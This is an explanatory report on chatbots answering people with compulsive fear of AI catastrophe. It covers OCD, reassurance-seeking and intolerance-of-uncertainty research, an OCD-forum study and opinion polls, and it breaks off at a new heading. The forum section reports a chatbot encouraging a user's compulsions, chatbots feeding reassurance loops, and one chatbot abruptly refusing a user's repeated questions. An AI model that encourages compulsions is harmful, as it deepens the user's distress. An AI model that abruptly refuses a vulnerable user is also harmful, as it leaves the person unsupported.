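# How chatbots should answer people caught in compulsive fear of AI catastrophe

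## The fear, the question and the compulsion

Some people who are afraid of artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly ask chatbots whether it will kill everyone, or whether some future AI will punish them in particular. A comforting answer settles them for a few minutes or a few hours, and then they ask again. Psychologists know this habit well from other fears, such as fears of illness and contamination, and regard it as a common feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). It is harder to say how a chatbot should reply, because reassurance can strengthen the habit and nobody can honestly promise that advanced AI will turn out well. No trial found so far has tested any way of answering this fear, so advice has to rely on evidence from other fears or on argument.

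In an invented case, Owen, a bookkeeper, is in bed at twenty to midnight when he reads that a researcher has quit an AI company with a warning about everyone's safety. He opens a chatbot and types, "Is AI going to kill everyone?" The chatbot replies that experts disagree, that many of them think extinction unlikely, that a lot of people work on preventing it, and that his fear is understandable. He feels relieved and puts the phone down. Twenty minutes later he picks it up and asks whether the experts who call extinction unlikely might have a motive for playing it down. This is the same question in new words, and the chatbot answers it in the same soothing tone, at greater length. By half past one he has also asked about dates, whether his daughter will grow up, and what exactly "unlikely" means, though he knows he has learned almost nothing since the first reply.

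News like the story that set Owen off is easy to find. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, described one such departure from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe.

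Owen fears AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by advanced AI. Other people fear that an AI will punish them. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010, imagines a future AI that punishes those who knew of it and did not help create it. The person who started the online discussion *How do people stop spiraling about Roko's basilisk* was losing sleep over it. Whether either fear is justified is a separate question from how repeatedly asking about it affects the person.

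### The clinical words

An obsession is an unwanted, distressing thought, image or urge that keeps returning. *The Practical Epistemology of Having OCD*, an essay by someone who has lived with the disorder, gives the definition from the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, in which the person experiences the thoughts as intrusive and tries to ignore or suppress them. A songwriter who enjoys having a tune in her head all week has a recurring thought, but not an obsession in this sense.

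A compulsion is a repeated act, physical or mental, that a person performs to relieve the distress of an obsession. Washing and checking locks are familiar physical examples. Mental compulsions, such as going over an argument in one's head, are harder for others to notice because they look like ordinary thinking or aren't visible at all. Almost any act can become a compulsion. For example, the OCD Center of Los Angeles, a therapy clinic, lists rereading articles about OCD to be certain that one's thoughts really are OCD.

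OCD is a disorder in which obsessions, compulsions or both do real harm to a person's life or take up much time, with more than an hour a day as the DSM-5's rough guide. Occhino-Moede and colleagues (2026) put the share of people with OCD at 1 to 3%, and USC's *Too Helpful to Help* (2026) puts it at up to 3% worldwide. Many of these people do not know they have it. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) cites research in which more than ten years often passed between the first symptoms and a diagnosis, and a recent report that as many as three quarters of American cases go undiagnosed. A chatbot therefore cannot count on a user like Owen to mention OCD, because he may never have heard the term applied to himself.

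Reassurance seeking means asking another person or source to confirm that something feared is not true. Everyone does it, and it is usually harmless, as when a patient asks a doctor whether a lump is benign, hears that it is, and goes home. It becomes excessive when the person keeps asking despite already knowing the answer. Clinicians distinguish it from seeking support, which means asking for help to bear the distress without having the feared question answered again. They call it accommodation when other people take part in someone's compulsions, for instance by answering the same question each time it comes up.

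In these terms, Owen's obsession is the recurring thought that AI will kill his daughter, and his compulsion is the typing. One bad night does not mean he has OCD. If such nights continue for months and he starts arriving late for work, a clinician would want to look into it.

### Anxiety, delusion and reasoned worry

Several other states of mind can produce the same first question, and the right response to them is not the same.

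Generalised anxiety disorder is persistent, hard-to-control worry about many ordinary matters, such as money, health and work. AI may well be one of them. But the worry tends to move from one subject to another, and the person usually sees it as an excessive amount of a sensible concern rather than as a foreign, intrusive thought. People with generalised anxiety also ask for reassurance, so that alone does not distinguish it from OCD. A narrow fear points towards OCD when it is tied to a particular act that the person feels driven to repeat. Many people have both conditions.

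A delusion is easier to distinguish, at least in clear cases. Someone with a delusion that an AI has singled them out for punishment is sure of it, so they do not ask whether it is true. Owen is unsure, and that torments him. Clearer Thinking's *A conversation with a person with OCD* (2025), a podcast episode with the writer David Adam, gives two clinical markers that separate OCD from psychosis. In OCD, the thoughts go against what the person wants or values, and the person can still tell a fear from a fact. A contributor to the British mental health charity Mind, writing about intrusive thoughts unrelated to AI, says that although you may know logically that the thought is false, "you must keep checking to be sure." The distinction is not always clear, however. Under the DSM-5, people with OCD can have little or no insight into their fears, and a frightened person's doubt can become conviction.

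Reasoned worry about AI is the hardest to tell apart from compulsive fear, because its content can be word for word the same. Plenty of well-informed people have weighed the arguments and concluded that catastrophe is a real possibility, and they are not always calm about it. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting everything and everyone one values to be destroyed within a decade or two, but its advice to readers is measured: to think for themselves, be patient about helping and not act rashly. So neither the strength of a person's feelings nor the probability they put on disaster is a good test of whether their fear is compulsive.

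A better way to tell a reasoned worry from a compulsion is to look at why the person wants an answer. Someone with a reasoned worry asks to find something out, while someone with a compulsion asks to stop feeling afraid. The answer may or may not change the first person's opinion or plans, but either way they get on with the day. NOCD's *Existential OCD*, a page from a company that provides OCD therapy, makes a similar distinction for questions about death and the meaning of life. Many people ponder these questions now and then, but people with "existential OCD" feel compelled to answer them and become more distressed when they find no final answer. The page lists hours of online research and requests for reassurance among the compulsions. "Existential OCD" is an informal label that clinicians and sufferers use, not a separate diagnosis.

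The same person may hold a considered view that AI is dangerous and also feel a compulsion to go over that view forty times a day. Treating the compulsion does not require giving up the view.

### One hundred posts from an OCD forum

The closest thing to direct evidence on AI and OCD is a small study by Grace Barkhuff, a computing researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has OCD herself. She searched a popular OCD forum on Reddit for posts containing "AI" or "ChatGPT", sorted the results by relevance and kept the first hundred that qualified. She skipped two posts by writers who said they were under 18 and two that were not about AI. She categorised the posts without a second reader to check her work. She also reworded every quotation to protect the posters, so the phrases quoted from the study here are her paraphrases. Her paper gives the collection date as January 2025, presumably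 a slip for January 2026, since seven of the posts are from 2026.

Thirty-five posts described obsessions about AI, and 31 described compulsions that involved it. Thirty-eight contained general conversation, much of it warnings to other sufferers. A few posts fell into more than one category.

Barkhuff classed 16 of the 35 posts about obsessions as existential, the largest group. One of these posters had been following the news and wrote, "I'm worried AI is going to destroy the world." The label also covers fears other than extinction. Another poster in the group dreaded that AI would soon copy everything that makes people human, and Barkhuff includes the fear of losing one's job or art to AI, as with a musician who worried about starving once a bot could make music more cheaply. She gives no separate count of people who feared AI catastrophe. Among the remaining posts, students were terrified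 that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using AI, one person worried about having hurt a chatbot's feelings, and another avoided one technology company after another for fear of supporting something wrong.

The compulsions were more alike, and Barkhuff found three kinds. In reassurance seeking, people asked a chatbot to tell them that a fear was unfounded, as one poster did about a possible pregnancy. In confession, they told the chatbot about something they had done or thought, hoping to hear that it was acceptable. In decision-making, they had the chatbot choose for them; a 23-year-old had asked it what to study and even what to do in old age. Many of the posters used the clinical terms and knew what they were doing, and several wanted advice on how to stop.

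Some posters now took their worries to a chatbot instead of to people. One guessed that "my friends think I'm better since I stopped annoying them", but was now telling ChatGPT the strange thoughts instead. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than a search engine because it would go into the specifics of any worry. A third hadn't sought out an AI, but the automatic answers at the top of a web search gave them a new obsession and then reassurance about it.

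Not everybody complained. One poster, who expected the forum to disapprove, wrote that reassurance from AI always helped to end a spiral. Another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, until they realized the conversations were not private, which became a new fear. These reports should be taken at face value, but compulsions do provide short-term relief, so the reports don't show how the same people were doing a month later.

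In one post, the writer described repeatedly asking ChatGPT for reassurance until one day it stopped answering those questions and could not be persuaded to resume. Another person reported that generative AI had encouraged them to perform compulsions. Barkhuff treats the two accounts as a sign of inconsistency, which seems fair. It is unclear from the quoted words whether the refusal helped the person who received it.

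Barkhuff concludes that chatbots in their current form harm people with OCD by acting as "Reassurance Robots". She suggests that they might decline questions a user has asked repeatedly, pause conversations that have gone on for hours, or respond differently to themes common in OCD. The forum posts she collected are not enough to establish harm, because a forum search finds only people who chose to write, a large share of whom are in trouble, and nobody measured their symptoms before and after. One poster had felt more anxious since turning to ChatGPT and wondered whether that was the cause. Barkhuff's argument rests mainly on older research into accommodation by relatives and friends. She calls the study exploratory, and it is best read as proof that the experiences it describes happen, not as a measure of how often.

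Some of the posters in the study feared AI, and some sought reassurance from a chatbot, but none of the quoted posts shows a person in Owen's position, asking a chatbot whether AI will end the world. It is reasonable to infer from the study that some people do both, but this is not one of its findings.

Like chatbots, forums can become places where people seek and receive reassurance, which can make OCD worse. Sun, Pittenger and Ching (2025) noted this risk in a study of r/OCD, a Reddit forum with more than 180,000 users and 100 to 200 new posts a day.

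### People frightened by AI risk

People who have written about their own cases provide better evidence that fear of AI catastrophe itself can take an obsessive-compulsive form. They are few and self-selected, and they wrote mostly on LessWrong, a forum where people constantly discuss the dangers of AI.

The most detailed account is *szeth's shortform*, by a user with a diagnosis of OCD. szeth wrote that the subject is "almost perfectly designed to oneshot people with OCD", or floor them in a single blow, because the stakes are enormous, the outcome is uncertain, and a whole community discusses it day and night and regards inquiry as a virtue. szeth used to run through the same arguments against doom again and again, to the point of being unable to function. This included rereading the same LessWrong posts. szeth thought they could recite one of them, which argues that AI will be easy to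 make safe, almost word for word. The rereading brought some short-term relief, but its main long-term effect was to keep the subject in mind.

szeth also checks the front door lock four times before leaving home, and draws an interesting comparison. Checking the lock feels as if it matters, because a door left open might let in a burglar. Going over old arguments has no such excuse, since szeth does not believe "on any level" that these thoughts change anyone's chance of surviving AI. The urge was there all the same. No chatbot comes into the story, but a person who rereads a comforting essay until they know it by heart is doing much what Owen does with his phone.

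Two people replied with similar experiences. One had feared nuclear war, watching the news constantly, listening for air-raid sirens and checking the sky from the window. The other had spent most of a year reading rebuttals of AI doom and searching the internet for ways to cope, and said none of the reading had helped. Recognising the OCD, making a sincere effort to avoid the topic for six months and finding other things to do seemed to work. This person now felt able to assess the risks more critically, which suggests the reading had not improved their judgement either.

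Dread of AI does not always come with a compulsion. Whestler, another LessWrong user, was having "a particularly bad time" with thoughts of AI doom but did not mention OCD or rituals. Two sessions with a therapist had produced only blank looks. Whestler had noticed feeling better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, with no change in beliefs. If this holds for others, people can feel better without first being persuaded that the danger is small. However, this is one person's observation, and avoidance has problems of its own.

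Therapists may be becoming more familiar with fears about AI. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) describes a New York Times interview with Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who now regularly hears these fears from clients, including some outside the technology industry.

### Concern is common

Most Americans are at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the question as "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could potentially" make it easy to report concern, and a person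 may do so after a few seconds' thought and then carry on with their day.

Roser used only polls that choose their respondents at random, as Quinnipiac does by dialling random telephone numbers. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can give misleading results. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

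Public unease about AI has grown. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, though that question covers jobs, privacy and many other issues as well as extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about that outcome rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

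Yet few people seem preoccupied. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters from the early summer of 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but ranked at least two other issues above AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. This suggests that even people with a grim belief about AI usually still care about other things, though a ranking of political issues doesn't measure how much they worry.

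We have not found a count of people who compulsively seek reassurance about AI catastrophe or punishment by an AI. The polls measure concern, not rituals, and we can't estimate a rate from Barkhuff's hundred posts because she picked them for mentioning AI. We can set a rough upper limit for people with OCD. If 3% of people have OCD, and all of them were among the 73% whom Quinnipiac found concerned, they would make up about 4% of the concerned. The number whose OCD centers on AI must be smaller. People without the full disorder can also fall into compulsive asking, and we have no similar limit for them.

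A survey described in *OCD, Suicide, AI*, a recruitment page by Smith, a clinical psychologist, may show whether people with OCD use AI platforms for reassurance and whether those who do have more severe symptoms. Its stated purpose concerns AI as the source of reassurance, so the results may not distinguish people who also fear AI.

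## How reassurance keeps a fear going

Owen's evening followed a reassurance loop, in which fear prompts a question, a comforting answer brings short relief, and then doubt returns and prompts the next question. No study found so far has examined this loop in people who fear AI catastrophe. The evidence comes from studies of people with OCD, people with health anxiety (a persistent fear of being or becoming seriously ill), medical patients and student volunteers.

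### Once round the loop

For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety. The people with OCD usually sought reassurance because of a doubt, a worry about contamination or an intrusive thought, often about doing harm. Those with health anxiety usually sought it because of a thought about illness or a bodily sensation, such as chest pain. Eight people in each group sought reassurance every day. Most asked outright, but some asked indirectly. One participant who was unsure about the bathroom taps would claim that a tap was behaving oddly and call somebody in to look at it, so that the other person would be the last to have seen it.

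Reassurance brings relief, which makes the person more likely to ask again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an act becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Someone whose headache goes away after taking a tablet, for example, will take one sooner next time. All ten participants with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, and one felt "almost like a different person". Only half of those with health anxiety felt any better, yet they kept asking. Relief can't fully explain their behaviour unless occasional relief is enough to sustain it. Parrish and Radomsky, in *An Experimental Investigation of Factors Involved in Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, think it may be, because even an occasional believable answer would reward the habit.

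After reassurance, the doubt returns. One participant with OCD described immediate relief and then "getting grabbed in the guts again". Another, with health anxiety, would leave the doctor's room and immediately think of something else she should have asked. The doubt returns partly because the person scrutinizes the answer. Participants with OCD listened closely and watched the other person's face and manner to judge whether they were hearing the truth. Parrish and Radomsky quote a person with OCD who once asked a boyfriend whether the stove was off and did not quite trust his "yeah". Now he has to reply, "I saw it; I heard it; I know it; and I promise". Few answers remain convincing under such scrutiny, especially to someone who finds not knowing threatening in itself, a tendency called intolerance of uncertainty.

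Paul Salkovskis, a clinical psychologist who co-wrote the interview study, regards excessive reassurance seeking as a safety behaviour. People use safety behaviours to prevent an outcome they fear, but doing so also keeps them from learning whether the behaviour was needed. Someone who always asks about the stove never finds out that nothing would have happened if they hadn't asked. Owen can't learn this about AI, because one night without a catastrophe doesn't show that the next twenty years will be safe. He could still learn that the dread fades if he leaves the phone alone, but as long as he keeps asking, he will credit the answers for his calm.

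### Reassurance from doctors

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence that relief wears off, because doctors often reassure people and researchers can question the patients afterwards. In *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy*, Lucock, Morley and colleagues (1997) followed people who had a camera examination of the stomach for unexplained symptoms. They recruited 60 patients and left out ten whose results did not allow the doctor to reassure them. The doctor told the other 50 that there was nothing seriously wrong. The patients rated how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed they were seriously ill just before and just after the consultation, then a day, a week, a month and a year later.

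Forty-nine of the 50 patients said immediately afterwards that they felt reassured (the other patient's answer was missing), and worry fell at once. Lucock and colleagues divided the patients into thirds by their scores on a health anxiety questionnaire they had filled in the week before. In the two less anxious thirds, worry generally stayed down. In the most anxious third, it returned to near its starting level within 24 hours and was still there a year later.

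The study was small, it had no comparison group of patients who went without reassurance, and Lucock and colleagues say that they chose some of the analysis after seeing the results. The anxious patients' worry returned to roughly its earlier level but did not rise above it, so the study shows that the effect of reassurance wore off, but not that reassurance did harm. Lucock and colleagues nevertheless suggest that it may strengthen health anxiety in some people through negative reinforcement. They add that reassurance also misleads the doctor, because seeing the patient's relief rewards a hospital specialist for giving it, and the specialist may never see the worry return.

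Randomised trials of medical tests give a stricter comparison. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) discusses a meta-analysis by Rolfe and Burton, which pooled 14 trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to mean serious disease. Each trial chose at random which patients had a diagnostic test. In the three trials that measured worry about illness, testing made no clear difference. The odds ratio was 0.87, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.39, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Two trials found no effect on general anxiety. A normal test result is far better evidence than anyone can offer about the future of AI, and on average it did little to calm people. However, the tested patients went back to the doctor slightly less often (odds ratio 0.77), which does not fit well with the idea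 that a single reassurance starts a habit.

*Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance* (2015) pooled 14 trials with 4,872 people who had recent low back pain. Those who received education about their condition were slightly more reassured than those who received usual care. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation soon afterwards, and some of it lasted.

Keith Petrie and colleagues explained to patients with chest pain, before their test, what a normal result would mean. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a literature overview, reports mean reassurance scores afterwards of 42.0 for patients who had a discussion, 39.2 for those given a pamphlet and 35.8 for the control group. The difference remained a month later. In a later pilot trial, *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, discussion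 worked no better than a pamphlet, and only about half the patients in either group counted as reassured after one month and after six.

Petrie and Sherriff think the timing matters, because a patient who has already settled on a frightening explanation may take a normal result to mean that the doctor hasn't found the problem yet. They also think that offering a less serious explanation of the symptoms helps more than just saying that nothing is wrong. This counts against refusing to answer a frightened person's first question. But unlike these patients, Owen was no longer being told anything new by his fourth question.

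### Is asking a kind of checking?

The psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed in 2002 that people with OCD seek reassurance as a way of checking "by proxy", having someone else check for them. In his account of compulsive checking, which Parrish and Radomsky summarise, each check leaves the person feeling more threatened, more responsible and less sure of their memory of earlier checks, which makes another check more likely.

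Van den Hout and Kindt tested the part about memory in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003). Healthy volunteers, 39 in one experiment and 40 in another, turned on, turned off and checked three of the six rings on a virtual gas stove. They then said which rings they had checked and rated how far they trusted that memory. One group repeated the stove task many times, while the other did the same with virtual light bulbs. Both groups then went back to the stove and took the memory test again. The people who had kept checking the stove remembered the rings as accurately as before, but their memories were much less vivid and detailed, and they trusted them less. The light-bulb group showed no such change. A third experiment, without the first memory test, gave the same result. Van den Hout and Kindt proposed that a repeated task becomes automatic, so people take in less of what they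 see and are left with a faint memory they don't trust.

The finding has held up well. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 experiments of this type and found that repeated checking lowered confidence in memory by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. The one correction is that checking also lowered accuracy, by 0.34 standard deviations, a loss too small for most of the single experiments to detect. So people who check repeatedly have some reason to trust their memory less, but their confidence falls far more than their accuracy. Most of the more than 1,600 participants were healthy volunteers, and 93 were OCD patients.

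Repeating an action may make people trust their memory less, even when the action isn't checking. In *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013), 113 people repeatedly either checked or simply used a virtual object, and repeated use also led to distrust of memory. That distrust, in turn, seems to increase the urge to check. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes an experiment by Cuttler and colleagues in which participants whose confidence in their memory had dropped felt more doubt and stronger urges to check.

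This explanation fits repeated questions poorly. Parrish and Radomsky point out that asking someone whether the stove is off should not blur one's own memory of turning it off. An Oxford thesis found no link between poor memory confidence and reassurance seeking. Its abstract, in the university's record for *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it*, points instead to difficulty in judging how certain the reassurance is. szeth might recognise the effect from the stove experiments when checking the front door, but probably not when rereading arguments against doom. Owen remembers quite well what the chatbot told him, but he isn't sure it is true.

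Vague answers seem to make people want to ask again. Parrish and Radomsky had 176 students imagine scenes such as leaving home and wondering whether they had put out the dinner candles. The scenes varied in how much danger they involved and how responsible the student would be. Half the students then imagined a clear reply from someone who remembered seeing them blow the candles out. The other half imagined a vague reply, that they might have done so and everything was probably fine. Danger, responsibility and vagueness all went with more anxiety and stronger urges to check and to seek reassurance. The students were only imagining these situations, but the result is awkward for anyone answering Owen, because an honest reply about AI catastrophe has to sound more like the vague reply than the clear one.

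Leonhart's master's thesis, *Responsibility and Reassurance Seeking* (2016), measured what people did when they felt responsible. The experimenter dipped coffee cups in a bin of clean rubbish that looked filthy. The 78 students then washed the cups by an unfamiliar procedure, each alongside a partner who was secretly working for the experimenter. Some students signed a contract making them completely responsible for any harm to people who later used the cups, and others signed one saying they were not responsible at all. The experimenter then pretended that the video recording had failed and asked each student to talk over any uncertainty with the partner.

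The students with full responsibility reported stronger urges to seek reassurance, and listeners who did not know the study's hypotheses counted more reassurance seeking in their conversations. The two groups asked about the same number of direct questions. All of the extra seeking was indirect, through statements that invite agreement, such as remarking that the cups must be fine because the partner had watched the washing. Students felt less responsible after seeking reassurance, which supports the idea that asking for it shifts part of the responsibility to someone else.

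Seven of the ten people with OCD in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's study gave this as a motive. It may matter less to Owen, who does not think he controls what AI companies do. It could matter a great deal to someone frightened by Roko's basilisk, an imagined AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it, though no study has tested this.

### Families who answer

At home, a parent or partner often gives the reassurance. *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress* lists other forms of accommodation: relatives carry out rituals for the person with OCD, change the household's routines or help them avoid whatever sets off the obsession. Relatives hope to reduce distress and the time lost to compulsions. More than 90% of parents of children with OCD report at least some accommodation.

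Relatives tend to accommodate OCD more when it is more severe. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a systematic review, found this pattern in 16 of the 17 studies that examined it. The strength of the link varies. In one study, relatives' participation in rituals correlated at about 0.5 with both obsessions and compulsions (1 would be a perfect correlation), while some correlations for particular kinds of symptom were nearer 0.2.

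Accommodation may be correlated with more severe OCD because it makes the disorder worse, or because children who are more ill demand more of it from worn-out parents. Both could be true. Studies that follow children over time help a little to separate these explanations. According to *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD*, children whose families accommodated more before treatment tended to benefit less from it. The same paper reports a meta-analysis by McGrath and Abbott of 37 studies with 1,727 young people, in which treatment that involved the family reduced both symptoms and accommodation. But family treatment also teaches children and parents other things, and families may accommodate most when the OCD is hardest to treat, so neither result isolates the effect of answering a child's requests for reassurance.

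*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a planned study that could show whether symptoms or accommodation changes first. Parents and children will answer a few short questions about both three times a week, 72 times in all, before, during and after treatment.

Relatives often find it hard to stop giving reassurance, even when they know it keeps the fear going. The Oxford thesis found that caregivers had more trouble withholding reassurance if they believed accommodation was helpful, or if they struggled to put a later benefit ahead of an immediate one. For example, a father whose daughter is crying at bedtime can calm her within seconds by saying that nobody is going to die.

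### Does the asking cause the fear to last?

Relief followed by doubt would look much the same if reassurance did no harm. Fears come and go, so a question asked at the worst moment will often be followed by some improvement and later by another bad moment. Severe symptoms may also lead people to ask more often. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave questionnaires to 53 OCD patients and 591 other people, and found that patients with worse symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance. Participants filled in the questionnaires only once, so the results cannot show whether the carefulness or the illness came first.

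Findings from cancer clinics are a reason for caution about such links. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* reports that patients whose doctors volunteered more reassurance were more likely to become more anxious later. But reassurance no longer clearly predicted this increase once the analysis adjusted for other factors.

Diary studies, in which people report on themselves several times a day, can at least show the order of events. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare two theories. The usual view is that people perform compulsions to get rid of a distressing thought. The other is that compulsions are closer to habits, in which a cue sets off an urge and the person acts on it whether or not it does any good. The 179 participants each reported on one of their own compulsions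 three times a day for six weeks. Of these, 63 tracked a typical OCD behaviour such as checking or cleaning, and the others tracked binge eating or compulsive phone-checking.

Time spent on compulsions rose and fell with urges much more closely than with obsessive thoughts or anxiety. Only urges and attempts to resist predicted more compulsive behaviour at the next report, and those effects were small. This challenges the relief account. If part of Owen's asking is habit, the phone by the bed may be enough to start it, and a better argument about the odds of extinction would not change that part.

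The study also found no sign that performing a compulsion made people more anxious or obsessed at the next report, though one might expect that increase if each compulsion fed the fear. But the reports were five hours apart, so they would miss changes that happen within minutes. Owen went through his loop in twenty minutes, and Teckentrup and colleagues cite a study of mental compulsions in which the urge built up beforehand and subsided about a minute afterwards.

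A second diary study, *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Marzuki, Kosina and colleagues, 2026), suggests a larger role for doubt. For two weeks, 137 people who said they had an OCD diagnosis were asked to press a button in an app whenever they had symptoms. The app also asked them four times a day how confident they felt. When confidence was low, they were more likely to record symptoms within the next four hours, but symptoms did not predict lower confidence later. The pattern disappeared in the second week, by which time few participants were still recording symptoms, and the app asked about confidence in general, not trust in an answer. Even so, the results fit the part of the loop where doubt leads to a compulsion better than the part where the compulsion leads to more doubt.

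The direct test would be to give some people with OCD reassurance on request for several weeks, have others go without, and compare their symptoms at the end. None of the studies described here did this. There is good evidence that reassurance brings short-term relief in OCD. It is reasonable to infer from learning theory, patients' accounts and treatments that reduce accommodation that reassurance also keeps the disorder going for months or years, but clinicians often state this much more confidently than the evidence supports.

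### A little reassurance, for a while

Reassurance may not have to stop all at once, even if it does keep a fear going. Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran argued in 2008 that the judicious use of safety behaviours can help in treatment, especially early on or at its hardest points. A person who is allowed to keep one small protection for now might agree to face something they would otherwise avoid, and may learn from facing it.

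The usual reply is that protection keeps people from learning that they would have been fine without it. Someone who touches a dirty door handle in gloves and stays well can credit the gloves, and someone who gets through a frightening evening after a single comforting answer can credit the answer. Another practical worry is that a temporary aid becomes permanent. For reassurance, the main question in this disagreement is whether the person asks for less of it over time. One answer followed by an agreed stop is quite different from one answer an hour for as long as the person likes.

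Stopping reassurance suddenly also causes problems. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance from someone who depends on it to turning off the water for a person who washes compulsively. All of their participants became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and some of those with OCD also felt angry or abandoned. Most either kept asking the same person or tried to find somebody else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis also cite earlier work by Salkovskis and Kobori in which OCD patients felt better after getting reassurance than after not getting it, although the benefit shrank with time. Simply refusing reassurance may therefore distress people without stopping them from seeking it.

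### Support in place of an answer

Halldorsson and Salkovskis prefer to help people switch from seeking reassurance to seeking support. If Owen rings a friend and asks whether AI is going to kill everyone, the friend could reassure him by saying, "No, that's not going to happen." The friend could instead offer support, without making any claim about AI, by saying, "You sound worn out. Do you want to talk about something else until you're ready for bed?"

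The participants with OCD who could describe seeking support said they did so only occasionally and didn't feel compelled to. They tended to want support when they felt low or hopeless, and reassurance when they were afraid. They found support helpful, and other people gave it gladly. These are a few people's recollections, and they don't show that support shortens the disorder.

Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *How Do I Say This?*, compared two ways of not giving the answer. Participants did a kitchen task designed to make them feel that something might be unsafe while a partner watched, then asked the partner for reassurance before making a decision about safety. In one group of 51, the partner gave the kind of reply therapists typically teach relatives to use instead of accommodating. In the other group of 51, the partner gave support. Participants found the supportive replies much more helpful,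 by 1.22 standard deviations. Those given support also asked for reassurance somewhat less often, but the difference was only 0.33 standard deviations, which Neal and Radomsky call a trend, so it could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer a kind refusal to a plain one, but much weaker evidence that kindness reduces the asking, and a single session can't show what happens over months.

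The internet makes emotional support harder to get. Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD, describes research by Parsons and colleagues suggesting that people turn to others when they want emotional support, and are more likely to go online when they feel ashamed or expect to be judged. An earlier study by Parsons and Alden suggested that people may seek reassurance online about as often as they seek it from other people. If so, some of the people who most need emotional support are seeking reassurance online, where they expect only information.

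Some people may not see how support would help them. In the interviews, seven of the ten people with health anxiety could not think of a time when they had sought support for it, compared with one of the ten with OCD, and five of the seven saw no difference between support and reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suspect that this is because people with health anxiety consider their fears rational, so someone who thinks they have cancer wants a scan and sees little point in sympathy. Many people who fear AI catastrophe also consider their fear rational, and some have good arguments for it. They could see an offer of support as a way of avoiding the question, particularly if nobody has yet given them a straight answer.

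## Why no answer feels certain enough

Any honest reply about AI catastrophe leaves some doubt. Some people can live with that doubt and others can't, a difference psychologists attribute partly to intolerance of uncertainty. *Fearing the unknown* (2007), by the psychologist Nicholas Carleton and two colleagues, defines this as a tendency to find the possibility of a bad event unacceptable, "irrespective of the probability of occurrence". By this definition, a person can agree that a disaster is very unlikely and still be unable to accept that it might happen.

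The same paper cut an older 27-item questionnaire down to the 12 items that many researchers now use. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), so totals run from 12 to 60. Some items are about anxiety over the future. *How deep is your thought*, a study of girls with anorexia, gives the example "It frustrates me not having all the information I need." The other items are about whether uncertainty stops a person from acting. *Intolerance of uncertainty predicts fear of healthcare settings*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, includes the example "The smallest doubt can stop me from acting."

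### Neither pessimism nor curiosity

Better information can correct someone's overestimate of a danger. A nervous passenger who thinks that one flight in a thousand crashes should feel better on hearing the real figure. But a passenger who can't tolerate uncertainty may already know the real figure and still dread boarding, because it isn't zero.

The two problems often occur together. Morriss, in *Psychological mechanisms underpinning change in intolerance of uncertainty across anxiety-related disorders*, reports that people who score high on intolerance of uncertainty also see more threat in everyday uncertain situations. But a gambling study by Luhmann, Ishida and Hajcak, *Intolerance of uncertainty* (2011), suggests that high scorers have particular trouble waiting. They tended to prefer a smaller reward they might get at once to a larger one they might get later. Both rewards were uncertain,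 so this looks more like a dislike of suspense than a fear of losing.

Wanting information is also different from being unable to tolerate uncertainty. A curious reader who wonders how companies test their AI models enjoys finding out, and can leave the rest for tomorrow. Someone who can't tolerate uncertainty looks for information to escape an unpleasant state. According to Morriss, such people gather more information and check more, but not in every situation. In the pandemic study, people who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty were more afraid of healthcare settings but no more eager to be tested. Some people deal with uncertainty by refusing to think about it, so a person who never asks about AI may be as intolerant of uncertainty as one who asks all night.

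### How not knowing becomes the threat

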